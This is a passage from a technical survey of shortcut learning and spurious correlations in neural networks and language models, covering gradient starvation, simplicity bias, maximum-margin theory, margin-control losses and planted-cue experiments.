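Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for very wide neural networks. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which a network's output changes linearly with its parameters. The kernel measures how much training on one example changes the output on another. They also assume that separate parts of the network process the two features. If $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ now stand for the strengths of the two features in this kernel, the spurious part learns faster at first when

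$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c.$$

Under this condition, for an initial period, the expected loss on majority examples is below its starting value of $\ln 2$ and the expected loss on minority examples is above it. In a second version of the model, feature strengths vary from example to example. The loss on a minority example then rises at first only if its spurious feature is strong enough relative to its core feature, so the model may learn some minority examples from the start.

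To check the condition, Fazla and Hashemi trained a linear model on the two-feature inputs above, varied $\beta_s/\beta_c$ and $\alpha$, and recorded the highest loss that any minority example reached. They report that the model's behaviour changes where the condition predicts. This match needs careful interpretation, because in a linear model the kernel strengths are the squares of the feature sizes. Applied to the raw sizes, the condition indicates which weight grows faster. The minority margin initially falls when $\beta_s^2(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c^2$. At $\alpha=0.9$, this happens when the spurious feature is more than about 1.12 times the size of the core feature, but the spurious weight grows faster than the core weight only when that ratio exceeds 1.25.

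Fazla and Hashemi found the same order of learning in ResNet50, a standard image network, trained on Waterbirds. This dataset shows land and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and the background usually matches the bird. For land birds on land, the score from the background alone levelled off much sooner than the score from the bird alone. They then selected 10% of the training images, starting with those whose background was a poor guide to the type of bird. Ordinary training on this subset gave 92% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 81% for the full dataset and 62% for a random 10%. Each run minimised an average loss, so the difference came from the mix of examples, as the factor $2\alpha-1$ would suggest.

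### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues call the imbalance in size between the majority and minority groups a statistical skew. To test whether it could cause failures by itself, they studied tasks where the usual explanations for failure don't apply. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label, a linear classifier can use it, and the spurious feature is less reliable.

For the four-point data with both features of size 1, they solved the training path exactly. They used the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves like log loss once margins are large, and let the step size shrink to zero. Starting from zero weights, after training time $t$,

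$$w_c + w_s = \ln(1+2\alpha t), \qquad w_c - w_s = \ln\big(1+2(1-\alpha)t\big).$$

These formulas give the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight at any time.

| Training time $t$ | Ratio at $\alpha=0.9$ | Ratio at $\alpha=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Late in training, halving the ratio takes roughly the square of the time already spent, because the exponential shape of the loss makes the gradient shrink in proportion to $e^{-m}$ as margins grow. By $t=1{,}000$, the gradient on the core weight is about a thousandth of what it was at the start. The spurious weight rises towards $\tfrac12\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, which is 1.10 at $\alpha=0.9$, and never falls in this solution. Its influence fades only because the core weight grows.

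Here the minority margin is positive from the start, so the model makes no errors on the training distribution. Its remaining reliance on the spurious feature matters when that feature is stronger at deployment than in training. At $\alpha=0.9$ and $t=1{,}000$, the model would misclassify a minority example if its spurious feature were about six times its training size. Training a thousand times longer would only double that threshold.

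Nagarajan and colleagues also prove a bound for tasks with many core features. It assumes that the core features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority, and it again uses the exponential loss:

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}}{\ln t}\right) \le \frac{w_s(t)\,\beta_s}{|\mathbf{w}_c(t)\cdot\mathbf{x}_c|} \le O\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}{\ln t}\right).$$

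The middle term is the spurious feature's contribution to the score divided by that of the core features, and $\Omega$ and $O$ omit constant factors. Earlier work had shown that convergence could be as slow as $1/\ln t$. This result adds the dependence on $\alpha$. Both bounds are zero when the spurious feature is uninformative ($\alpha=0.5$) and rise as the correlation gets stronger.

This is difficult to test in neural networks because real datasets may also have what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew, which can make even a fully trained linear model use the spurious feature. They avoided this problem by duplicating data. For the control dataset, they made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. For the skewed dataset, they repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one.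 This left the geometry unchanged because it added no new distinct points.

The experiment used a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs. In both cases, the networks trained on the skewed data were less accurate when the spurious feature's size or correlation with the label changed. The photograph version contained only 5,000 distinct images, which kept accuracy low overall, but the comparison within each task is still fair.

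The result also makes it harder to blame a failure on the objective alone or on gradient descent alone. Any model that fits the control data perfectly also fits the skewed data perfectly, so averaging does not rule out the robust solution. But the average gives the repeated examples more weight, and that weight determines the direction of the early steps. Averaging can therefore contribute to a failure even when the robust model has equally low loss.

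### Gradient starvation

In the worked example, the core weight's push falls from 0.38 to 0.11, which is an instance of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for cases where the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) gave it a formal definition based on feature strength.

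They start from a linearised network and a table of how much each parameter affects the output on each training example. A standard decomposition splits this table into independent directions, which they call features. Feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$. The network's response to it, $z_j$, is the sum of the margins on all examples, each weighted by how much of the feature the example contains. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

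$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

where the star marks the response at the optimum of the training loss. In words, making one feature stronger leaves the trained network responding less to the other.

Starvation requires the features to be coupled. If each example contained only one feature, fitting it would not affect how the others are learned. When examples contain a mixture, the network can fit them through the stronger feature, and they then supply little gradient for the weaker one. Theorem 2 in the paper shows that, for two weakly coupled features with $s_1^2 > s_2^2$, $dz_2^*/ds_1^2$ is negative, so strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's learned response to the weaker one.

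The theorem concerns the optimum of a loss that includes a small penalty on large parameters (weight decay). In the four-point example, a model trained without this penalty eventually stops relying on the spurious feature. With weight decay, the core weight stays finite, and at any finite core weight a small spurious weight still lowers the average loss. The model at the penalised optimum therefore still relies partly on the spurious feature, and longer training does not change this.

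Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate starvation with two classes of points arranged as interlocking crescents, known as two moons. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two nearly identical versions. In one, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the other, they shifted the points slightly to leave a gap of 0.1 through which a straight line could pass. The network then relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, dropout, weight decay, a different optimiser and a different architecture each failed to produce a curved boundary.

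If vanishing gradients cause the problem, preventing the network from becoming very confident should reduce it. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's raw output scores, or logits:

$$\ln(1+e^{-y\hat y}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\hat y^{\,2},$$

where $\hat y$ is the logit for one example. In their equations, this removes the coupling between examples completely. The four-point example shows why it can work. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalised loss on any single example is lowest at a margin of about 1.63. The only way to give both majority and minority examples that margin is to set the core weight to 1.63 and the spurious weight to zero. This is true for every $\alpha$ below 1, although the objective is still an average.

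On CIFAR-10, networks trained with and without the penalty both fitted 99.9% of the training images and scored about 93% on ordinary test images. When the researchers made small adversarial changes to the test images, accuracy was 67.7% with the penalty and 30.1% without it. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set. For this task, the researchers modified the penalty and tuned its four settings separately for each hair colour. The modified penalty raised accuracy in the worst group from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

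A third test, on the coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, is weaker evidence for starvation. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% but lowered training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%. Minimising the average loss in that task requires using colour, so the penalty helped by changing which solution was optimal. Pezeshki and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the penalty's settings using the test data. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, the penalised network did as badly as the ordinary one, so it had still learned the colour but had also learned the shape well enough to override it.

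They add that starvation can be useful when the strongest feature is also reliable in deployment, because ignoring weaker features then helps protect the network from fitting noise.

### Frequent, strong and simple features

Papers on learning order often treat frequent, strong and simple features as if they were the same, but these properties can come apart.

| Property | Meaning | In the two-feature example |
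|---|---|---|
| Frequent | appears in, or agrees with the label in, many training examples | set by $\alpha$ |
| Strong | changes the score a lot for a given change in the parameters | set by $\beta$ |
| Simple | separates the classes with a simple boundary | the same for both features |

Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that frequency and strength can substitute for each other. They study a network with one hidden layer on two easily separated classes, where every example in a class is the same vector. The time the network needs to reach a given confidence on a class is inversely proportional to the class's frequency and to the length of its vector. If one class is nine times as common as the other and the vectors are equally long, the network learns it about nine times sooner. Tripling the length of the rarer class's vector would reduce the ratio of learning times to about three.

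Simplicity needs a separate definition. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. A "5-slab" feature, on which the two classes alternate across five regions, needs four.

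They built datasets with one linear feature and up to 249 5-slab features, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. To test which features a trained network used, they shuffled features across the test examples, as Marty and colleagues later did. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network to guessing. Shuffling all 249 complex features at once had no effect on how well it ranked the examples. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the linear one.

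The same happened with images made of a handwritten digit above a photograph. Images in one class always showed a zero above a car, and images in the other always showed a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many coordinates of pure noise. After a few steps, the weights on the linear feature were far larger than those on the 3-slab feature, which had barely moved from their starting values. The two-feature derivation suggests why. In logistic regression at zero weights, the negative gradient for a feature's weight is half the feature's average product with the label. On a 3-slab feature, one class sits in the middle and the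 other on both sides. If the two sides are equally common, the average product is zero, so the first step does not change the weight. The linear feature's weight changes from the first step, and by the time a network could combine units to represent the slab, little loss is left to reduce.

In a further experiment, the simple linear feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex 7-slab feature still predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data from the same distribution. This is strong evidence that gradient descent causes the preference for the simple feature, because a model that used a complex feature would have had lower expected loss. The gap in average training loss was much smaller, since the networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples right, presumably by memorising many of the cases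 where the linear feature failed.

Negation words, the spurious cue in MultiNLI, appear in only about 7% of its hypotheses, so frequency alone would not make a network learn them early. Simplicity could help explain it, because a rule that checks for a single word is very simple. A pretrained model may also represent negation strongly before fine-tuning begins, and that strength would contribute too.

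### Where language models depart from the theory

Several of these results assume a linearised network, in which the available features are fixed before training starts, whereas real networks build new features as they learn. The theorem of Shah and colleagues does not need this approximation, though it covers only one hidden layer and artificial data. Experiments with ordinary image networks are consistent with the proofs, so the effect is unlikely to come from linearisation. The restriction to two classes also seems minor, because spectral decoupling raised accuracy under adversarial changes from 14.3% to 24.9% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

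A more serious difference is that most of the theory requires a loss that can approach zero. The expected next-token loss on natural text cannot, because several continuations are usually possible. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) examines this case for linear models given a fixed representation of each context. When the loss can reach its lower bound, the entropy of the data, gradient descent makes the differences between the scores of the possible next tokens match their log-odds.

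If token A follows a context 70% of the time and token B 30%, the score of A ends up $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$ above that of B. Each occurrence still produces a sizeable gradient, but the gradients from A and B point in opposite directions and cancel on average. Because the score difference has a finite target, the very slow logarithmic approach described by Nagarajan and colleagues does not apply to the choice between A and B. It can still apply to tokens that never follow the context, since driving their probability to zero requires the score difference to grow without limit.

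A strong feature also can't starve another in quite the same way when it leaves some of the outcome unexplained. In the earlier example with an 80% reliable core feature and a 90% reliable spurious one, the average gradient vanishes only when both features have their optimal weights. Gradient descent may learn the spurious feature sooner, but with enough training it reaches the optimum. Any remaining reliance on the spurious feature is due to the objective. The theory of starvation fits fine-tuning on tasks with definite answers much better, because a model can drive its training loss on them close to zero.

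Two recent papers apply the idea more directly to language models, but neither describes quite the same mechanism. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that common, easy tokens produce much larger gradients than rare, informative ones and use up the training budget. This can happen early in training, but log loss gives a large gradient to any token the model still predicts badly, so fitting the easy tokens does not remove the gradient from the hard ones. In gradient starvation, a feature's gradient disappears because the model already gets the same examples right using another feature.

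*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that syntax dominates the gradient in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and so masks meaning. Its proof approximates the loss near a minimum by a quadratic function and assumes that the loss curves much more steeply along syntactic directions, which makes learning faster along them. But in this quadratic, progress along the syntactic directions does not affect the gradient along the semantic ones. The proof therefore explains why a model would learn semantics later, but does not show that learning syntax holds semantics back.

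There is also some negative evidence from language modelling. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained groups of networks using methods meant to make each network learn different features. This overcame spurious correlations in simple settings. In image classification, penalising similarity between the networks' internal representations worked better than combining independently trained networks. In language modelling, neither several versions of that penalty nor three other methods clearly beat independently trained networks on text from a different distribution. This may be because starvation is weaker when the loss cannot approach zero, or because the methods failed to make the language models learn different features.

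## Theory: why training to zero loss does not undo the shortcut

In the four-point example, the spurious feature's share of the score shrinks towards zero if training goes on forever. But Puli and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a shortcut on a task with a perfect core feature is only a sign of unfinished training. They trained a linear model on data in which the core feature always equals the label, and continued until the training loss was around one billionth. On test data with the correlation between the shortcut and the label reversed, the model was right on fewer than 40% of examples. A model that used only the core feature could have reached an equally low loss and made no errors.

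### The maximum-margin solution

Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers the log loss. The loss therefore never reaches zero at any finite weights, and the weights keep growing. Predictions depend only on the direction of the weight vector, which is set by the ratios between the weights. To compare directions fairly, researchers fix the vector's length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

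For a given norm, the maximum-margin classifier is the one whose smallest margin on the training set is as large as possible. An equivalent definition requires a margin of at least 1 on every example and looks for the smallest norm that achieves it:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\ \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

In this form, the norm penalises large weights. A feature with large values needs only a small weight to produce a large margin, so using it adds little to the norm.

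Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on log loss converges to this direction whenever a linear model can separate the classes. It does so from any starting point and with any small enough step size, even though the loss contains no term for the norm. Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias.

An example with a large margin $m$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$. An example with margin 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with margin 10. If the weights double, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Late in training, almost the whole gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so each step mainly increases those margins.

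This also makes the frequency of an example irrelevant in the limit, because the maximum-margin direction depends only on which points are in the training set. A thousand copies of an example multiply its gradient by a thousand, but an extra margin of 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) cancels that, and 6.9 becomes negligible as margins grow.

After $t$ steps, the loss is roughly proportional to $1/t$, but the direction of the weights converges only at the logarithmic rate seen in the four-point example. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why long training often improves accuracy on ordinary test data. In one of their CIFAR-10 runs, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% after 50 epochs (passes through the data) to 8.9% after 4,000, by which time the network made no training errors.

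The results for deep networks are less complete. *Position* (2026) describes extensions to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. It also cites experiments in which margins kept growing after networks had fitted their training images. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a family of training algorithms, which margin grows depends on the algorithm. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, did not reach the usual maximum-margin solution on a small dataset even after two million epochs.

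### Geometric skew

On the four-point data, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. Any weight on it raises the majority's margins and lowers the minority's by the same amount, so the smallest margin can only fall. Nagarajan and colleagues ask why the classifier does use the spurious feature on realistic data, where the core feature also determines the label.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that core features vary in strength from example to example. They fitted maximum-margin classifiers to transformed images of handwritten digits, with no spurious feature present, and found that the norm needed for a margin of 1 grew with the number of images. They saw the same on CIFAR-10. They don't prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult cases. A small minority group would then need a smaller norm than the full dataset, a difference they call a geometric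 skew.

Suppose the core feature always has the right sign, but its size varies. In the most difficult majority example, its size is 0.2. The minority group has few examples, and none happens to have a core feature smaller than 1. The spurious feature always has size 1. These invented figures are enough to work out both classifiers.

| Classifier | Core weight | Spurious weight | Norm | Margin on a new minority example with core size 0.2 |
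|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Maximum-margin | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.80 | −0.33 |

Both classifiers have a margin of at least 1 on every training example. The core-only classifier needs a core weight of 5 to reach that margin on the weakest majority example. The other classifier relies mostly on the spurious feature for that example, and needs only enough core weight to outweigh the spurious feature on the minority examples. Its norm is much smaller, so gradient descent converges to it. That classifier misclassifies any new minority example whose core feature is smaller than 0.4.

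Nagarajan and colleagues bound the spurious weight for a class of such tasks. Let $r$ be the norm needed to fit the minority with core features, divided by the norm needed to fit everything with them. If the spurious feature is $+1$ or $-1$, then

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_s\ \le\ \frac{1}{r}-1.$$

In the invented example, $r=0.2$, so the bounds are 0.11 and 4, and the actual weight, 0.67, lies between them. As the minority shrinks, $r$ approaches zero and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the spurious feature would then lower a margin of 1 by about 2, making it negative. When the two norms are equal, the upper bound is zero and the classifier is robust.

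This reliance on the spurious feature doesn't fade with longer training, unlike the effect of statistical skew. Nagarajan and colleagues also added a line to CIFAR-10 images whose colour matched the class only during training. A standard image network's accuracy fell by at least 10 points when the colour no longer matched the class. They attribute the drop to geometric skew, since larger portions of the dataset required larger norms in that network too.

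### Memorising the exceptions with noise

Puli and colleagues remove the variation in the core feature and add noise instead. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = (Bz,\ y,\ \delta).$$

The first entry is the shortcut, where $z$ matches the label $y$ with probability $\rho$ and $B$ sets the entry's size. The second is the core feature, which always equals $y$. The remaining $d-2$ entries, $\delta$, are random noise with variance 1, drawn separately for each example.

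In their simulation, the model trained on 1,000 examples with $d=300$, $B=10$ and $\rho=0.9$, and the test data had $\rho=0.1$. Training accuracy was 100%. Test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% on the exceptions, which is worse than chance. Yet the loss on the exceptions in the training set had also gone to zero, so the model must have fitted them using something that new exceptions don't share.

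The noise lets the model fit the exceptions while still relying on the shortcut. For example, a training set might have 10 exceptions and about 1,000 noise entries, with $B=10$. Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, for a squared norm of 1. A shortcut weight of 0.1 has a squared norm of only 0.01, and gives a margin of $+1$ on the majority and $-1$ on the exceptions. Each exception then needs another 2 units of margin.

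The noise weights can supply this if they equal 0.002 times the sum of the ten exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. A noise vector of 1,000 entries has a squared length of about 1,000, so each exception's margin rises by about $0.002\times 1{,}000 = 2$. Other examples have unrelated noise, so their margins shift by only about 0.2 in a random direction. The squared norm of the noise weights is about 0.04, which brings the total to 0.05, a twentieth of the squared norm needed to use the core feature. Correcting for chance overlaps between noise vectors raises the total somewhat, but it stays well below 1. These weights do not help a new exception, so its margin is about $-1$ and the model misclassifies it.

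Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues makes this rigorous. With $n$ training examples, of which $k$ are exceptions, suppose that

$$k<\frac{n}{10},\qquad d\ge C_1\,k\log(3n),\qquad B> C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $n$ is large enough. Then, with probability at least $1-1/(3n)$, the shortcut contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier's score than the core feature does. Accuracy on new exceptions is therefore at most 50%. The proof compares the smallest norm possible for classifiers that rely more on the core feature with the norm of a construction like the one above. It applies even to some models with fewer parameters than training examples.

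The theorem and the simulation support each other less than they seem to. The value of $C_1$ in the proof is in the millions, so the theorem does not cover the simulation's 300 dimensions. With about 100 exceptions, as in the simulation, the construction would have a squared norm of about 1.34, which is more than the core-only classifier's 1. The direction of the weights converges much more slowly than the loss, so even with a training loss of one billionth, part of the failure in the simulation may come from slow convergence and not from the maximum-margin solution itself. In another run, with 200 dimensions, Puli and colleagues got 100% test accuracy from a model that still gave some weight to the shortcut.

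Weight decay is the usual remedy for fitting noise. In a version with 800 dimensions, a very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger ones made it worse. Puli and colleagues argue that a tighter limit on the norm favours the combination of shortcut and noise even more, because that combination needs a smaller norm.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested whether noise is necessary for the failure. They used a similar task in which the spurious feature was easier to learn and matched the label 90% of the time. Without noise that differed between examples, the model learned the spurious feature first, then switched to the core feature and did well on new minority examples. With such noise, it memorised the minority examples and never switched. Memorisation can therefore keep the failure from showing up in training accuracy.

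Larger networks show signs of this. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies small sets of neurons that strongly affect accuracy on minority training examples but barely affect accuracy on majority ones. This fits the idea that a network handles exceptions separately, although it doesn't show that a bias towards large margins is the cause.

### Losses that keep margins equal

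The maximum-margin criterion constrains only the smallest margin, so the others can differ freely. This allows models to rely on a shortcut, with large margins on the majority of examples and small ones on the exceptions. Puli and colleagues therefore propose training for equal margins.

By their Theorem 2, a linear classifier with fewer features than training examples and the same positive margin on every example uses only the core feature, with probability 1. The noise varies from example to example, so any weight on it would make the margins unequal. The shortcut raises margins on the majority and lowers them on the exceptions, so its weight must also be zero. With more features than examples, equal margins no longer guarantee that the classifier ignores the shortcut, because it can use the noise to even out the margins.

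Log loss always rewards a larger margin. Puli and colleagues replace it with "margin-control" losses, which decrease until the margin reaches a threshold and then increase. They tested four of these losses on image tasks and on one language task, CivilComments, which asks whether an online comment is toxic and where the shortcut is the mention of certain demographic identities. They fine-tuned BERT and measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, averaged over two runs. In one setting they used group labels on validation data to choose hyperparameters, and in the other they had no group labels.

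| Loss | Treatment of large margins | Worst-group accuracy, tuned with group labels | Tuned without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | rewards them without limit | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| σ-damp | shrinks the margin before computing log loss | 69.6% | 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | reverses the reward beyond a threshold | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| Marg-log | adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the squared score | 68.4% | 66.8% |
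| Spectral decoupling | adds a penalty on the squared score | 69.9% | 67.8% |

σ-damp, for instance, replaces the model's margin $m$ with $m\,(1-\sigma(m/T))$, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns scores into probabilities and $T$ is a setting. The replacement peaks at $0.278\,T$, when $m$ is about $1.28\,T$, and any further increase in $m$ raises the loss.

*Gradient Starvation* introduced the spectral decoupling penalty to stop one feature from cutting off the gradient for another. Puli and colleagues dispute that this explains the penalty's effect on their own task. The starvation theory assumes that different training examples barely overlap, but in their data two examples that share a label and a shortcut value overlap heavily. The penalty still gave 100% test accuracy on the linear task. Equal margins explain that result without the assumption, and also explain why the other three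 losses work.

All four losses are still averages that weight every example equally. For a linear model trained on separable data, reweighting the examples doesn't change the direction that gradient descent eventually reaches, but changing the shape of the loss can. So these failures depend on the shape of the loss as well as on averaging.

The size of the gain on language is less certain. Bayat and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 69.5% on CivilComments for ordinary ERM when they selected models using group labels. That is as good as the margin-control losses in Puli and colleagues' experiments. The two setups may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that tuning matters about as much as the loss. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues saw ERM's worst-group accuracy vary by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. They think high values of both keep margins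 from growing, much as the margin-control losses do.

Bayat and colleagues change the average differently. For each example, they obtain a prediction from a model that did not train on it, which shows how well the example can be predicted without memorising it. They then adjust the main model's scores so that examples with wrong held-out predictions count for more. On MultiNLI, this raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 74.6% and lowered average accuracy from 82.4% to 79.4%, again with group labels used to select the model. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy to 74.0%. Without group labels, the gain was about five points on MultiNLI and about one on CivilComments.

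Controlling margins is not always enough. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse squared loss, which penalises scores that are too high as well as too low. They study a linear model on data that form clusters, some large and some small. If the cluster centres are at right angles and each has length 1, the best weight for the direction of cluster $k$ has size

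$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{v+\pi_k},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $v$ is the average variance within clusters. For a majority cluster with 45% of the data and a minority cluster with 5%, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83 when $v=0.01$. At $v=0.5$ they are 0.47 and 0.09, so the majority direction has about five times the influence.

Lim and colleagues conclude that the bias towards large margins is not the only major cause of shortcuts. Their result doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which assumes a core feature with exactly the same value for every example of a class. When examples vary in every direction, no linear model can give them all equal margins. The weights above also minimise the expected squared loss, so in this case the objective itself favours the majority direction, at least for a linear model.

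### Larger models and noisy core features

An earlier account also uses the norm, but to explain the effect of model size. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied models large enough to fit every training example in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They weighted the loss so that each group counted equally. On the CelebA hair-colour task, their smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Wider networks reached zero training error and improved average test error, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%.

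Their explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. One of their simulations has 3,000 training examples, 10% of them in the minority. The core features are so noisy that even the best use of them gives the wrong answer on about 16% of examples, so a model relying on them would have to memorise roughly 480. A model relying on the spurious features, which are almost noiseless, has to memorise only the 300 minority examples. In a simplified linear version, they prove that the squared norm of the weights grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses the core feature.

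Puli and colleagues object that this account doesn't explain failures that occur even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, because when the core feature is noisy, the best predictor for the training distribution also uses the shortcut. This is true of ordinary ERM, but when the groups are weighted equally, the spurious feature in the simulation carries no information about the label, so the best predictor for the weighted distribution ignores it. The weights affect what a small model learns because it can't fit every training example. A large model can reach zero loss with or without the weights, and its maximum-margin solution is the same either way. For large models, then, this account also attributes the failure to which zero-loss solution training selects.

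The theory correctly predicts that removing majority examples should work better than giving them less weight. Removal changes which points the model has to fit and makes the core feature easier to use. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a group-balanced 3.4% of CelebA's training data, its error was 15.1% in the worst group and 11.1% on average. The smallest network, trained on all the data with equal group weights, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%.

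### Fine-tuning and pretraining

Fine-tuning a language model on a classification task comes fairly close to this theory's conditions. The dataset is fixed, the model sees each example several times, and it can often fit all of them. The BERT model fitted almost all of MultiNLI's training pairs but did badly on its worst group in testing, as it would if it had memorised the exceptions. The theory also gives a reason why group DRO, which reweights the groups, helps little once the training loss is near zero.

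The theorems don't match the experiments exactly, because they describe the end of very long training, while Puli and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for only 10 epochs, with a variant of Adam and with weight decay. Some comments in CivilComments also have ambiguous labels, so the core feature there may not predict the label perfectly. For a linear model on fixed features, the starting weights don't affect the final direction, but pretraining still matters because it changes the features. If it makes the core feature stronger or more uniform across examples, the model can use that feature with a smaller weight norm, and the shortcut loses some of its advantage.

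Pretraining in a single pass over a corpus is much further from these conditions. The model trains on each passage once, so its loss on a passage reflects what it learned from other text. Memorising the noise in one passage doesn't lower the loss on the next, except where the corpus repeats text. The average loss also can't approach zero.

Some bias towards large margins may remain. In the linear models that Thrampoulidis analyses, one part of the weights separates tokens seen after a context from those never seen there, and this part grows in a direction that maximises a margin specific to next-token prediction. This could matter when the right continuation was absent from the training text. But the result assumes that training can reach the lowest possible loss on a fixed set of contexts, and a single pass over varied text stops well short of that loss.

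## Experiments with planted cues in language models

Most of the theory of shortcuts concerns linear models and small networks. To find out whether language models learn shortcuts in the same way, researchers plant a cue, a feature added to the training data that predicts the answer but has no bearing on the task. They train the model as usual, then test it on examples where the cue predicts the wrong answer.

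*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) uses surnames as the cue and varies how strongly they predict a personal attribute. When the link was strong, models asked about people not in the training data tended to give the attribute associated with the surname.

A model that reacts to a natural cue is not always making a mistake. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation words. A good model should ignore the punctuation, but it has to use the negation word, because "not" can change what a sentence means. Planted cues avoid this problem because the researcher makes the cue irrelevant and sets how often it agrees with the answer.

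The cleanest tests give a model the same question with and without the cue, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the cue. Repeating the test on a second model, trained on data without the cue, shows how much of that difference would have existed without training on the cue.

### Sentence structure as a cue

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, used sentence structure as a cue to subject matter. They took facts that each link two entities, such as Paris and France, from a knowledge base derived from Wikipedia. The facts covered 17 relations (country, occupation, genre and so on) from four domains: places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each relation a single template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The country template, for example, produced sentences of the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association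 with Y". The training set had 21,606 examples.

They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, at sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The model's task was to complete each sentence with the second entity. In-domain tests paired the entities with the template of their own relation, and cross-domain tests paired them with a template from another domain. Each test came in five wordings:

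- **Exact** prompts repeat the training wording.
- **Synonym** prompts replace words with similar ones and keep the structure.
- **Antonym** prompts replace words with opposites and keep the structure.
- **Disfluent** prompts fill the structure with random words.
- **Paraphrase** prompts keep the meaning and change the structure.

The table gives accuracy for the instruction-tuned versions of the models, in-domain and then cross-domain.

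| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
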